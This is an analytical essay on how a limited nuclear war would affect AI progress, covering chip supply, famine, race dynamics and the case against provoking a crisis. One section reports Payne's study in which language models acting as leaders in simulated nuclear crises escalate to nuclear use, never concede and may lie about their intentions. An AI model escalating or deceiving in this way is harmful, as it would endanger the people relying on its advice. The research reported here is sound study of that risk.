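| Weapons used on cities | Size of each, in kilotons | Killed by the explosions | Soot, in tonnes | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 27 million | 5 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 52 million | 16 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 97 million | 27 million | 1.4 billion |
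| 250 | 100 | 127 million | 37 million | 2.1 billion |

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. In the smallest case, the world's main crops would provide about 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years, the largest drop since records began in 1961. There would still be enough food for everyone if countries shared it evenly, so the 255 million people in that row would starve largely because governments kept food at home.

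Neither India nor Pakistan makes advanced chips, but many of the engineers who design them work in India, and losing them would hurt companies around the world. Otherwise, an exchange of 100 nuclear weapons between the two countries would probably affect AI through a recession and high food prices, which might reduce investment without stopping chip production.

The larger cases would be much worse for the countries that lead in AI. With 27 million tonnes of soot, modelled calories from crops and fish fall by 30 to 86 percent in a group of nuclear-armed countries that includes the United States and China, but by less than 10 percent in India and Pakistan, which are warmer. Toon and colleagues predict that the American Northeast and Midwest would lose more than half their rainfall. Chip factories need a lot of very clean water. Solar panels and hydroelectric dams would also produce less electricity,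 and a government rationing food would have more urgent uses for its money than data centres.

### How reliable the soot estimates are

The effect of a South Asian war on AI therefore depends heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Toon and colleagues calculate this city by city. They assume that a 15-kiloton bomb starts fires over 13 square kilometres, the area they think burned at Hiroshima. For each person in that area, they count 11,000 kilograms of material that can burn, including buildings, furniture and fuel. In their calculation, about 2 percent of this turns into soot and rain removes a fifth of the soot on its way up, leaving 176 kilograms per person (11,000 × 0.02 × 0.8).

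If the population density is 40,000 people per square kilometre, the fire covers an area where 520,000 people live and produces about 92,000 tonnes of soot. A hundred such fires would produce about nine million tonnes. Toon and colleagues estimate 8.7 million tonnes for 100 real targets. The famine estimate for 100 weapons uses an older figure of five million tonnes.

Sunlight then heats the soot, which rises into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. Scientists saw this happen on a small scale after forest fires in British Columbia put about 6,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere in August 2017. Within two months, the smoke had risen from 12 kilometres to more than 23. These observations support the theory about what soot does once it is high up, but not estimates of how much soot a burning city would send there.

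Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached a much lower estimate in 2018. They simulated the fire from one 15-kiloton explosion in detail and found that it would not lift enough smoke to affect the climate widely. Toon and colleagues object that the simulated target was a thinly populated area about eight kilometres from the centre of Atlanta. The area had about one gram of fuel per square centimetre, roughly a tenth of what Toon's group estimates for the least crowded urban target in its own scenario. Evidence from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in strong winds, needs at least four grams per square centimetre.

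That is a good objection to using one suburb to represent a hundred city centres. But Toon and colleagues' own figures are probably too high. They assume that a firestorm burns everything in its area, which they admit is an upper limit, and they ignore rubble, which might bury a fifth of the fuel or more.

The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not settle the dispute. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on harvests, and is especially large for fires and human behaviour. Past wartime fires may be a poor guide to modern cities, which have different building materials and fire protection. Nobody knows how well rubble burns, or how reliably a city fire would push smoke into the stratosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided on the question.

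If the low estimate is right, an India–Pakistan war would be a human catastrophe, but its effects outside the region, including on the AI industry, would be mostly economic. Under the high estimates, the war would threaten the food supply of nearly every country that trains frontier AI. The evidence rules out neither possibility, though even the higher estimates imply that the United States would have enough food after a war of 100 weapons.

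### A war that reaches Taiwan or South Korea

In 2017 Michael Zagurek estimated for *38 North*, a website about North Korea, that a North Korean nuclear attack on Seoul and Tokyo could kill up to 2.1 million people and injure 7.7 million. He assumed an arsenal of about 25 weapons. If each were the size of the Hiroshima bomb, they would produce at most two or three million tonnes of soot by the calculation above, which is below the range in the famine estimates. But North Korea has tested a much larger weapon, and larger bombs would produce more soot.

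The number of deaths in a nuclear war over Taiwan would depend mainly on whether anyone attacked cities. A weapon used against ships at sea might kill thousands of sailors, while one over Taipei could kill hundreds of thousands. Soot from the fires would be unlikely to block enough sunlight to cause famine unless the war became much larger. But Taiwan and South Korea import much of their food and could go hungry if shipping stopped.

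Either war could damage the AI industry more than a far deadlier one in South Asia. Chip factories can stop working without being hit, because they need a steady supply of electricity, chemicals and spare parts, and engineers who are willing to come to work. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, normally stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas, and no longer has a working nuclear reactor. If tankers stopped arriving, its factories would soon have to compete with homes and hospitals for power.

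South Korea could lose its memory-chip factories in the same way. Without those memory chips, Nvidia's partners could not finish AI chips even if TSMC's factories in Taiwan and Arizona were untouched. South Korea also makes many of the large transformers that American power companies need to connect new data centres.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the world's yearly output, even if no nuclear weapons were used. Much of that loss would come from chip shortages and the collapse of trade between China and the West. Chinese AI developers might lose less of their chip supply than American developers, because American export controls have already pushed them towards chips made in China. But if China were fighting the war, it would face sanctions and perhaps attacks on its territory.

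Replacing the lost factories would take years. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, even with experienced engineers from Taiwan and equipment from Europe and Japan. After a war, many of those engineers might be dead or unable to leave Taiwan, and governments would be competing for the same machines.

### What two years without new chips would cost

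A simple calculation gives a sense of how long the delay might be. Suppose that the compute used for the largest training run normally grows fivefold a year, and that better algorithms let developers get three times as much out of the same compute each year. Both rates are close to published estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Multiplying them gives 15-fold growth in effective compute each year, or 225-fold over two years.

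If a war stopped all deliveries of new chips for two years and developers could not make their largest training runs any bigger, algorithms would still improve 9-fold. Effective compute would therefore grow 9-fold instead of 225-fold, leaving developers with 1/25 of the effective compute they would otherwise have had.

At the normal rate of 15-fold a year, they would take about 1.2 years to grow 25-fold (ln 25 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.19). If normal growth resumed after the two years, AI would therefore be about 14 months behind where it would have been. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately.

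| During two years without new chips | Growth in effective compute | Delay compared with no war |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve as usual | 9-fold | 1.2 years |
| Algorithms improve only threefold in two years | 3-fold | 1.6 years |
| Algorithms do not improve | None | 2 years |
| Algorithms improve as usual, and developers pool five times as many chips for the largest run | 45-fold | 0.6 years |

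The slower rates of algorithmic progress are plausible because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use chips. With no new chips, they would have to divide their existing ones between experiments and training. Some improvements may also help only at larger scales, so developers could not benefit from them until they had more compute. But a shortage would give researchers a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute.

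Pooling chips would shorten the delay. Any one training run uses only a minority of AI chips, because the rest are answering customers' questions, running experiments or owned by other companies. A government that considered AI vital to its defence could take over several companies' data centres and use them for one training run. The chips would need fast connections. The companies' customers would lose service, but a government at war might accept that. Developers could also train a model for longer.

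Some assumptions make the calculation too optimistic about AI progress. Chips break down, a war could destroy some data centres, and a financial crash could keep growth from returning to normal even after factories reopened. If restarting chip production took four years, better algorithms alone would give 81-fold growth instead of about 50,000-fold, and the delay would be about 2.4 years. The fivefold growth might have slowed anyway, since it requires ever more money.

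Rebuilding could make the delay shorter than the table shows, because the table's figures are based on developers never making up for the chips they missed. If they made up for all of them in the year after the stoppage, effective compute would grow 375-fold in that year instead of 15-fold, and the delay would disappear. Factories are very unlikely to recover that quickly, but making up for even some of the missed chips would make progress unusually fast.

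People who worry about AI safety call this problem a hardware overhang. During the shortage, researchers would keep improving their algorithms but couldn't use them at full scale until more chips arrived. Stronger models would then appear in quicker succession, leaving safety researchers less time to study each one. A war could therefore delay superintelligence by a year or so but make the last part of its development more dangerous.

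### Which wars would slow AI

On an internet forum about AI risk, one commenter answered a question about what could stop AI research if very capable AI was close. The commenter wrote that a nuclear exchange between the major powers "will not slow down AI significantly" if many developed countries survive it. Such a war might even speed AI up, the commenter thought, because people would see AI as "a new protective weapon", and only a war aimed at the AI industry and the world economy might stop it. The commenter did not endorse such a war, saying it would be about as likely to cause human extinction as AI is.

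This is a few sentences of opinion with no supporting estimates. The calculation above is consistent with the first claim as long as chip production continues or restarts fairly soon. A European war that left Asian factories working might give AI developers a bad year on the stock market. A war between India and Pakistan might hurt them more, but mainly if the higher soot estimates are right.

However, the number of developed countries that survive is a poor measure of a war's effect on AI. A war over Taiwan could leave almost every rich country standing and still stop most production of AI chips. It would probably slow AI more than the commenter expected, perhaps by one to three years, and this could happen without anyone targeting the AI industry. Whether the war would speed AI up depends on what governments chose to do afterward, which cannot be predicted from damage estimates.

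Another reply in the same discussion suggested that a war could delay AI by decades if it damaged civilisation badly enough to stop technological progress. A war between the United States and Russia with thousands of weapons could conceivably do that. After a limited war, the world would still have the published research, the trained models and most of the people who know how to build the next ones.

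### Delay by damage and delay by choice

Governments could also restrict AI more precisely than a war would. The concentration that makes chip supply vulnerable would make a restriction easier to enforce. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments could stop AI chip production fairly easily and would need to monitor only a small number of suppliers to catch cheating. AI chips differ enough from phone chips that a halt could spare ordinary electronics. A war that closed Taiwan's factories would also stop production of chips for phones, cars and medical equipment.

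Stopping new chips would not be enough by itself, as the calculation shows, because algorithms would keep improving and developers could pool the chips they had. Governments could address this by also limiting the size of training runs and tracking existing chips, but war damage would do neither. Every surviving developer would still be free to train the strongest model it could, and losing its supply of new chips would give it a good reason to hurry.

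A limited nuclear conflict could also make a later agreement to restrict AI harder to check. After losing access to Taiwan's chips, the United States, China, Japan and Europe would probably all spend heavily on chip factories of their own. Inspectors who could once have enforced a treaty at a handful of sites would then have to cover many more, some of them in countries that had just been at war. They would also have to find chips that companies had moved, hidden or sold during the fighting.

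War damage would delay AI development only until engineers repaired it, whether or not anyone had made AI safer by then. Safety researchers would also be short of chips and money, and would have to compete with reconstruction for them. If governments instead chose to limit AI development, they could keep the limit until developers had shown that they could control stronger systems, and could fund research on that control in the meantime.

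## Whether governments would restrict AI after a limited nuclear conflict

Damage from a limited nuclear war might delay AI by a year or two. A longer slowdown would happen only if governments imposed one, and their decision would depend first on whether people thought AI had helped cause the war.

### A war blamed on AI

Governments keep most details of their nuclear command systems secret, so outsiders do not know how much AI they contain. American officers describe AI as a way to sort warning data and intelligence faster. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI must never make the decisions. Some automation of launch orders long predates today's AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing launch orders to its missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter relies on sensors and fixed rules, and by most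 accounts a few officers in a bunker still have to act before any missile launches.

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022. The Lima statement is not binding and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision, not the information behind it, so a president could keep the promise and still order a launch because an AI warning system had reported missiles that did not exist.

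AI could also give commanders bad advice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) behave as leaders of invented nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act. Only that player knew the move had not been deliberate.

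In 95 percent of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. In 76 percent, a player at least threatened strategic nuclear strikes, the kind that destroy cities. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases simulated accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme moves. No model chose any of the eight options for giving something up, even when losing.

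GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A real missile warning would leave only minutes to decide, so a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might not be cautious in a real crisis.

The games are weak evidence about a real crisis. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, which encourages aggression, and no people played the same games for comparison. Quester (2005), in *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken*, recalls that human players in Cold War exercises were surprisingly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in exercises meant to explore nuclear war. But he warns that people may behave unnaturally when they know they are playing a role. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic danger is that a tired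 official would trust a model's confident recommendation.

If AI helped to start a war, the public might never find out. Investigators would need records from a secret command system, and the war might have destroyed some of them. The government responsible would have to admit that its software had started a nuclear war, although it might rather blame software than its generals. Its enemy might dismiss the explanation as an excuse. Players in Payne's games could not tell a rival's accident from a deliberate attack, and real governments would have the same difficulty.

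If the attribution were clear and both governments accepted it, the easiest response would be to ban AI from nuclear command. Diplomats could start from the wording agreed in Lima, officers who had just seen the system fail might support them, and AI companies would lose very little business.

Much of the anger might be directed at the weapons rather than the software. In *The World After*, Fitzpatrick (2009) considers how a new use of nuclear weapons would affect arms control. He expects that after an accidental strike, governments would hurry to secure their warheads and help newer nuclear powers do the same. He also thinks demands for disarmament could be strong even in the country that launched the strike and the country it hit. An accident is therefore more likely than a deliberate attack to lead to a shared response, but that response could leave AI companies unrestricted.

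Governments would be more likely to limit frontier AI if the fault lay in a general-purpose model. Few people would see a connection between a chatbot and a program that only reads radar signals. But a model that recommended a strike might be a version of a product used by millions, from a company already training its successor. People could then reasonably ask what the successor would do. Polls already show that most Americans want slower AI development, and Congress already has bills it could pass. The company would reply that the armed forces had used the model for a job it was never meant to do, or that a smarter model would have given better advice.

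Rivals would find it hard to verify a ban on AI in nuclear command. The software could run on a few machines inside a command centre that no government would open to foreign inspectors. A cap on large training runs would be easier to verify, because each run needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, but governments would find it much harder to agree on.

The most likely result is a narrow ban that depends on trust, perhaps with compulsory testing of any AI that armed forces buy. Supporters of a cap on AI training would have to persuade governments that the failure came from something that gets more dangerous as models improve, and that keeping AI out of command centres would not fix the problem.

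### A war that has nothing to do with AI

The idea that fear of atomic war would lead countries to unite is older than the atomic bomb. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells imagined a war in the 1950s in which "atomic bombs" destroy most of the world's capitals. The surviving rulers meet in a Swiss village, give up their sovereignty and form a world government, which begins securing every remaining bomb.

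The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument in his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", predicting that by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under a single government. He did not expect fear to be enough to unite humanity, and thought the most hopeful route was an alliance so strong that the Soviet Union would not dare to stay outside it.

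None of Russell's outcomes had happened by the end of the century. Hiroshima did lead to a plan for international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed. The war Wells imagined was far larger than a limited one, and its rulers had little left to defend. After a limited war, most governments would still have armies, rivals and a great deal to lose.

Fitzpatrick thinks that pictures of a destroyed city would lead people in many countries to demand nuclear disarmament. Governments might then agree to stricter inspections, a ban on making material for bombs, and international control of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Campaigners for AI limits could argue that AI needs similar controls, and the public would have just seen what an uncontrolled technology can do, but the reforms Fitzpatrick describes all concern nuclear weapons.

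Wartime governments can also act against an industry quickly. The US government halted civilian car production in February 1942 and closed most of the country's gold mines that October. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still gives the president wide powers over private companies. Biden used it in October 2023 to require AI developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

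During the Second World War, the US government closed car factories to build tanks and aircraft in them, and it expected gold miners to dig for more useful metals. A government at war would probably treat data centres in the same way, taking computing power away from chatbots and giving it to the armed forces. Commercial AI might suffer while military AI grew faster, much as the Second World War sped up work on radar, rockets, computers and the atomic bomb.

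Blame would be another obstacle, because survivors would want to punish the person or country that ordered the attack. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a long ground war against Iran. A majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. The war was hypothetical and the survey did not ask about technology, but the results suggest that people frightened of an enemy may want more powerful weapons rather than fewer.

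Relief work would also occupy the officials who might otherwise negotiate restrictions on AI. Some of them would say, perhaps correctly, that AI could help with the relief work.

In an essay that became the opening chapter of his book *Nuclear First Strike* (2006), Quester suggests that the world's reaction would depend on who used the weapon, against whom and why. An attack on a city would cause more outrage than one on a warship. People would be less shocked if a long and bloody conventional war had come first, and least shocked if the bomb seemed to end that war. After one explosion, two countries might be so appalled that they stopped fighting at once, or they might go on until they had destroyed each other's cities.

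Quester also thinks the world could restore the taboo on nuclear weapons after someone broke it. The Falklands War of 1982 did not start a series of naval wars, and the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 did not lead dozens of other countries to build bombs. Fitzpatrick adds that Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s did not make chemical weapons acceptable, although governments were slow to condemn it. If the nuclear taboo did recover, governments would have less reason to look for new dangers to control.

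Governments' response would depend heavily on whether the attacker gained anything. If it won the war by using nuclear weapons, other governments would want them more, and would probably also want any other technology that could give them a decisive advantage. If the attacker was ruined and isolated, restraint would be easier to defend. Fitzpatrick also fears that nuclear use could destroy the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty might then refuse a similar bargain on AI that left the United States and China ahead.

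### Why fear of disaster might not stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that fear alone will not slow AI, even if everyone shares it. In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan defines as AI that can do all human mental work at superhuman speed. The model is about AI disasters, not wars, but it helps show which beliefs a crisis would have to change.

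Suppose that a working AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The player who comes second gets a share S of the benefits. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs because the disaster would hurt the follower as much as the leader. It therefore cancels out when a player compares the two payoffs. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

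But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π], and this threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, a player deploys first even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

For example, suppose V is 10, I is 1, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing (S = 0).

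| | If a disaster costs each player 10 | If a disaster costs each player 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | −1 | −46 |
| Follower's expected payoff | −5 | −50 |
| V above which leading beats following | 2 | 2 |
| V above which the leader expects to gain | 12 | 102 |

Making the disaster ten times worse greatly lowers both players' payoffs, but the payoff for leading is still 4 higher than for following. Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race if it only persuades people that the disaster would be worse.

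Greater fear of an AI disaster might even speed up the race. If each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first. The value of going first for this reason is D, which measures how bad the player thinks a disaster would be, times the difference between the two AGIs' probabilities of causing one. If the probabilities differ by 0.2, raising D from 10 to 100 raises this value from 2 to 20.

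Tan argues that a warning shot matters only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. One way is to penalize only the leader. In the example with D at 10, a penalty of 20 for causing a disaster would raise the point at which leading beats following from 2 to 22. At 22, the expected benefits of AGI also cover the expected harm to both players. Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction, so Tan would make the leader deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. He admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller sum would still help. The other way is to promise the follower a share of the benefits. In the example, a share of about 45 percent would have the same effect as the penalty.

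The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the follower's payoff. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. He leaves out the possibility that both wait and each gets zero, which in the example is better than the leader's −1 and far better than −46. If each player could be sure the other would wait, both would wait, and a larger D would give them a stronger reason to.

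In a more hopeful RAND Corporation paper that Tan describes, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from an AI disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which each side has to expect the other to continue. Tan's model fairly describes 2026, but it means that the obstacle is each side's expectation about the other, which verification could change.

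Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would ease the race while both players were far from AGI. But he worries that near the end of the race, a player who could see that its rival was nearly ready might rush out an unsafe system first. He would therefore combine monitoring with a promise to share the benefits.

Tan also treats a warning shot as evidence about D, but it could equally be evidence about π. If a disaster lowered both players' estimate of the chance that AGI would be safe from 50 percent to 10 percent, the V above which leading beats following would rise from 2 to 10. That threshold would rise without limit as the chance of safety approached zero. So even in Tan's model, a disaster could slow the race if it showed that developers could not control their systems, but not if it showed only that AI can do a great deal of damage.

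The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Several AI companies have so far stayed close behind one another. Superintelligence might be different, since a system that improved itself could leave its rivals behind for good, but nobody has shown that it would. But giving the loser a modest share would not solve the problem. If the follower got 30 percent in the example, leading would be better than following once V exceeded 5, but the leader would expect to gain only once V reached about 17.

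A nuclear war unconnected with AI would provide no new evidence about D or π. It could make AGI more expensive to build, but doubling I would only raise the first threshold in the example from 2 to 4. Governments would probably value AI more for defence, and enemies would be less willing to share its benefits. In Tan's model, most of these changes would encourage racing. The exception would be a war that made two governments so eager to avoid another catastrophe that they started to trust each other's promises, or at least to allow inspections.

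### How much governments have left to build on

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. He writes that a halt would require governments to ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Each government would also have to let others check all of this.

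He cites the START treaties as a precedent, because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. New START, the last of them, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

The end of New START is a less encouraging precedent. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States wanted to resume them in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused and complained that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The two governments had already used the treaty's one five-year extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

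The war in Ukraine ended nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia had accepted for years, even though their forces were not fighting each other directly. Establishing an AI agreement would be harder than preserving those inspections, because none exists yet. The United States and China have a new dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they have no inspectors and no agreed way to count chips.

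Barnett thinks a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy impossible and could prevent any coordination on AI for as long as it lasted. Even if leaders on both sides came to believe that AI threatened everyone, they would have to rebuild diplomatic contacts while they were still enemies. They would also be under more pressure to develop AI that might win the war.

Some of the resulting changes would be very hard to undo. Barnett classifies a government's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, but progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. If a war postponed an agreement by three years, governments would need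 a compute cap 27 times lower to keep the same models out of reach, and would have to find much smaller groups of chips.

A dangerous model trained during the war would be harder to get rid of than missiles. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. Inspectors can watch engineers take a missile apart, but nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. The Soviet Union and the United States built thousands of missiles in the 1970s and later destroyed many of them. Governments that raced to build dangerous AI during a war might not be able to reverse what they had done.

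Barnett's argument is weaker for a nuclear war in which the United States and China were not enemies. If India and Pakistan fought, the United States and China would both want a ceasefire, though China is close to Pakistan and the United States has sought closer ties with India. Their diplomats might work together for months while television showed the results of a nuclear attack every day. Of the wars considered here that are unrelated to AI, this one would offer the best chance of a coordinated restriction.

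Even then, the two governments could act quickly only if they had already done much of the work. Barnett wants them to start now by locating existing AI chips, building tamper-resistant location checks into new ones and exchanging information about their largest data centres. These steps wouldn't commit them to a halt, but without them neither government would have a good way to tell whether the other was keeping to a limit announced after a war.

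## The dangers of provoking or hoping for a crisis

People who think that governments will restrain AI only after a disaster could try to provoke a crisis, or they could wait for something to go wrong and expect governments to act then. They could also support limits on AI that make war a little more likely, because another country might defy them. Serious people defend accepting some risk of war, and many people wait without thinking much about it. Provoking a nuclear war would be indefensible and would probably also fail to restrict AI.

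### Why nobody should provoke a crisis

Provoking a nuclear war would be mass murder. One bomb on a crowded city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and a war between India and Pakistan using 100 weapons might kill 27 million, not counting deaths from famine. Nearly all the victims would have had nothing to do with building AI, and none of them would have agreed to die for other people's safety.

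Nobody could promise that a nuclear war would stay limited, either. In June 1983 the Pentagon began a secret war game called Proud Prophet, with several hundred players. Caspar Weinberger, the US Secretary of Defense, and General John Vessey, the top US military officer, made the main American decisions through stand-ins. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, Weinberger first ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells to stop a Soviet breakthrough in Europe. The Soviet team replied in kind, and each side moved on to larger weapons. Both used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither trusted the other. The game ended in general nuclear war with half a billion simulated deaths, and games in 2004 and 2018 had similar outcomes.

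The American players followed NATO's plans, which called for an all-out attack if smaller ones failed, so the result partly reflects those plans. Most of the official report is also still secret. But the planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after limited strikes, and the experts who played the Soviet side did not accept one.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts at three workshops estimated how hypothetical crises with North Korea, Russia and China might escalate. Their estimates of the chance that one scenario involving China would end in a nuclear attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

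In about two-thirds of cases, the experts thought a nuclear conflict was most likely to end after the adversary's first use of a weapon in its region. They thought it less likely to end after an American nuclear response, and least likely to reach an attack on an American state. The study calls this view optimistic, but even the least likely of three outcomes can have a chance of almost one in three. The experts also thought the first use would most probably be a test or demonstration, which might kill nobody. A war that had already destroyed cities would probably be harder to stop.

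Claiming that a nuclear war was coming anyway would not excuse provoking one. In a survey published by Open Nuclear Network (2024), 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. Anyone who provoked a war that deadly would therefore probably cause one that would not otherwise have happened.

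A war is also unlikely to bring the hoped-for restriction on AI, since it would give governments reasons to want more AI and make inspections harder to negotiate. In a footnote to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt considers whether a nuclear war might do good by stopping humanity before it built something worse. He thinks this improbable because most people and technology would survive, and the surviving powers would be more hostile, more eager to rush towards powerful AI, and less willing to consider a pause.

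Carl Shulman, who studies long-term risks to humanity, thinks nuclear war threatens its future mostly in indirect ways. He doubts that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but thinks one that wrecked today's nuclear powers would disrupt international cooperation. It could also destroy democratic institutions that might not return, and leave one authoritarian government to dominate the world just as powerful AI arrived. A state might also release biological weapons when other countries were least able to defend themselves. Others in the same online discussion asked for evidence of the biological danger, and thought researchers knew too little about permanent dictatorship to estimate its likelihood. Shulman had a larger war in mind than the limited ones considered here, but a limited war could escalate. Even a small one would damage the trust that an AI treaty requires.

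If investigators discovered that someone had provoked a war to stop AI, people would blame the campaign against AI rather than the technology. A much smaller crime in 2026 suggests how this might go. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's "violent rhetoric" had helped create the climate for the attack. Shapira debated Alioto in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* and completely disagreed. Leaders of the movement had condemned violence, but they still had to spend time answering for the attack.

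Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues on practical grounds against such attacks. If somebody stopped one executive, researcher or company, others would buy the same chips and continue the same work. He also claims that violent movements lose public sympathy and tend to fail. The evidence for this is mixed. In the comments, one reader cites a 2021 analysis of laboratory experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Peaceful protest made people more favourable to the protesters' cause, while violent protest had a slightly negative effect that could have been due to chance. Another reader replied that violent groups that succeed can change how the story is told afterwards. These studies concern protests, though, and a cause responsible for a nuclear war would be unlikely to survive.

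### One mistaken person is enough

Suppose many people who want to help humanity could each take a drastic action, and each estimates, with some error, how much good it would do. Most conclude that it would do harm and hold back. The person who acts is likely to be the one who has overestimated the benefit the most. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse, and shows that when everyone acts on personal judgement alone, somebody takes such an action more often than is good for the group.

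*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

If 100 people each had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful action was justified, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Their errors would not be independent, because people in one movement read the same essays and talk to one another. This correlation would lower the chance that anyone made the mistake, but it would also make agreement among friends much weaker evidence that a plan was sound.

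Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of their argument, points out that they concede history does not clearly support the principle. Society owes something to people who published or protested when their colleagues thought they should not. But others can usually answer a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong and correct the record, while nobody can undo a nuclear war.

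### A sum that cannot justify it

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how weakly supported a cost-benefit argument for provoking a war would be. Suppose a war kills 27 million people directly and has a 10 percent chance of growing into an all-out war that kills 2 billion. The expected number of deaths is then 27 million + (0.1 × 2 billion) = 227 million, not counting famine after the smaller war.

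Suppose also that a lasting restriction on AI would reduce by 10 percentage points the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. It would then save 800 million lives in expectation. But the war's expected benefit is only those 800 million lives multiplied by the amount the war changes the chance of a restriction.

| Effect of the war on the chance of a lasting restriction | Expected lives saved from AI | Expected deaths from the war |
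|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 2 points | 16 million | 227 million |
| Raises it by 40 points | 320 million | 227 million |
| Lowers it by 2 points | −16 million | 227 million |

The answer depends on the figure in the first column, which has the least evidence behind it. Researchers can roughly estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but they have a very poor idea of how likely a war is to escalate. Nobody has observed the effect of a nuclear war on AI policy. The nearest precedent, Hiroshima, was followed by a failed treaty and an arms race, so the effect could well be negative.

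Counting the trillions of people who might live in the future if humanity survives, as some would, does not fix the argument, because it multiplies the loss in the last row and the gains in the other rows by the same factor. It would also give more weight to the lasting damage that Shulman describes, which the table leaves out.

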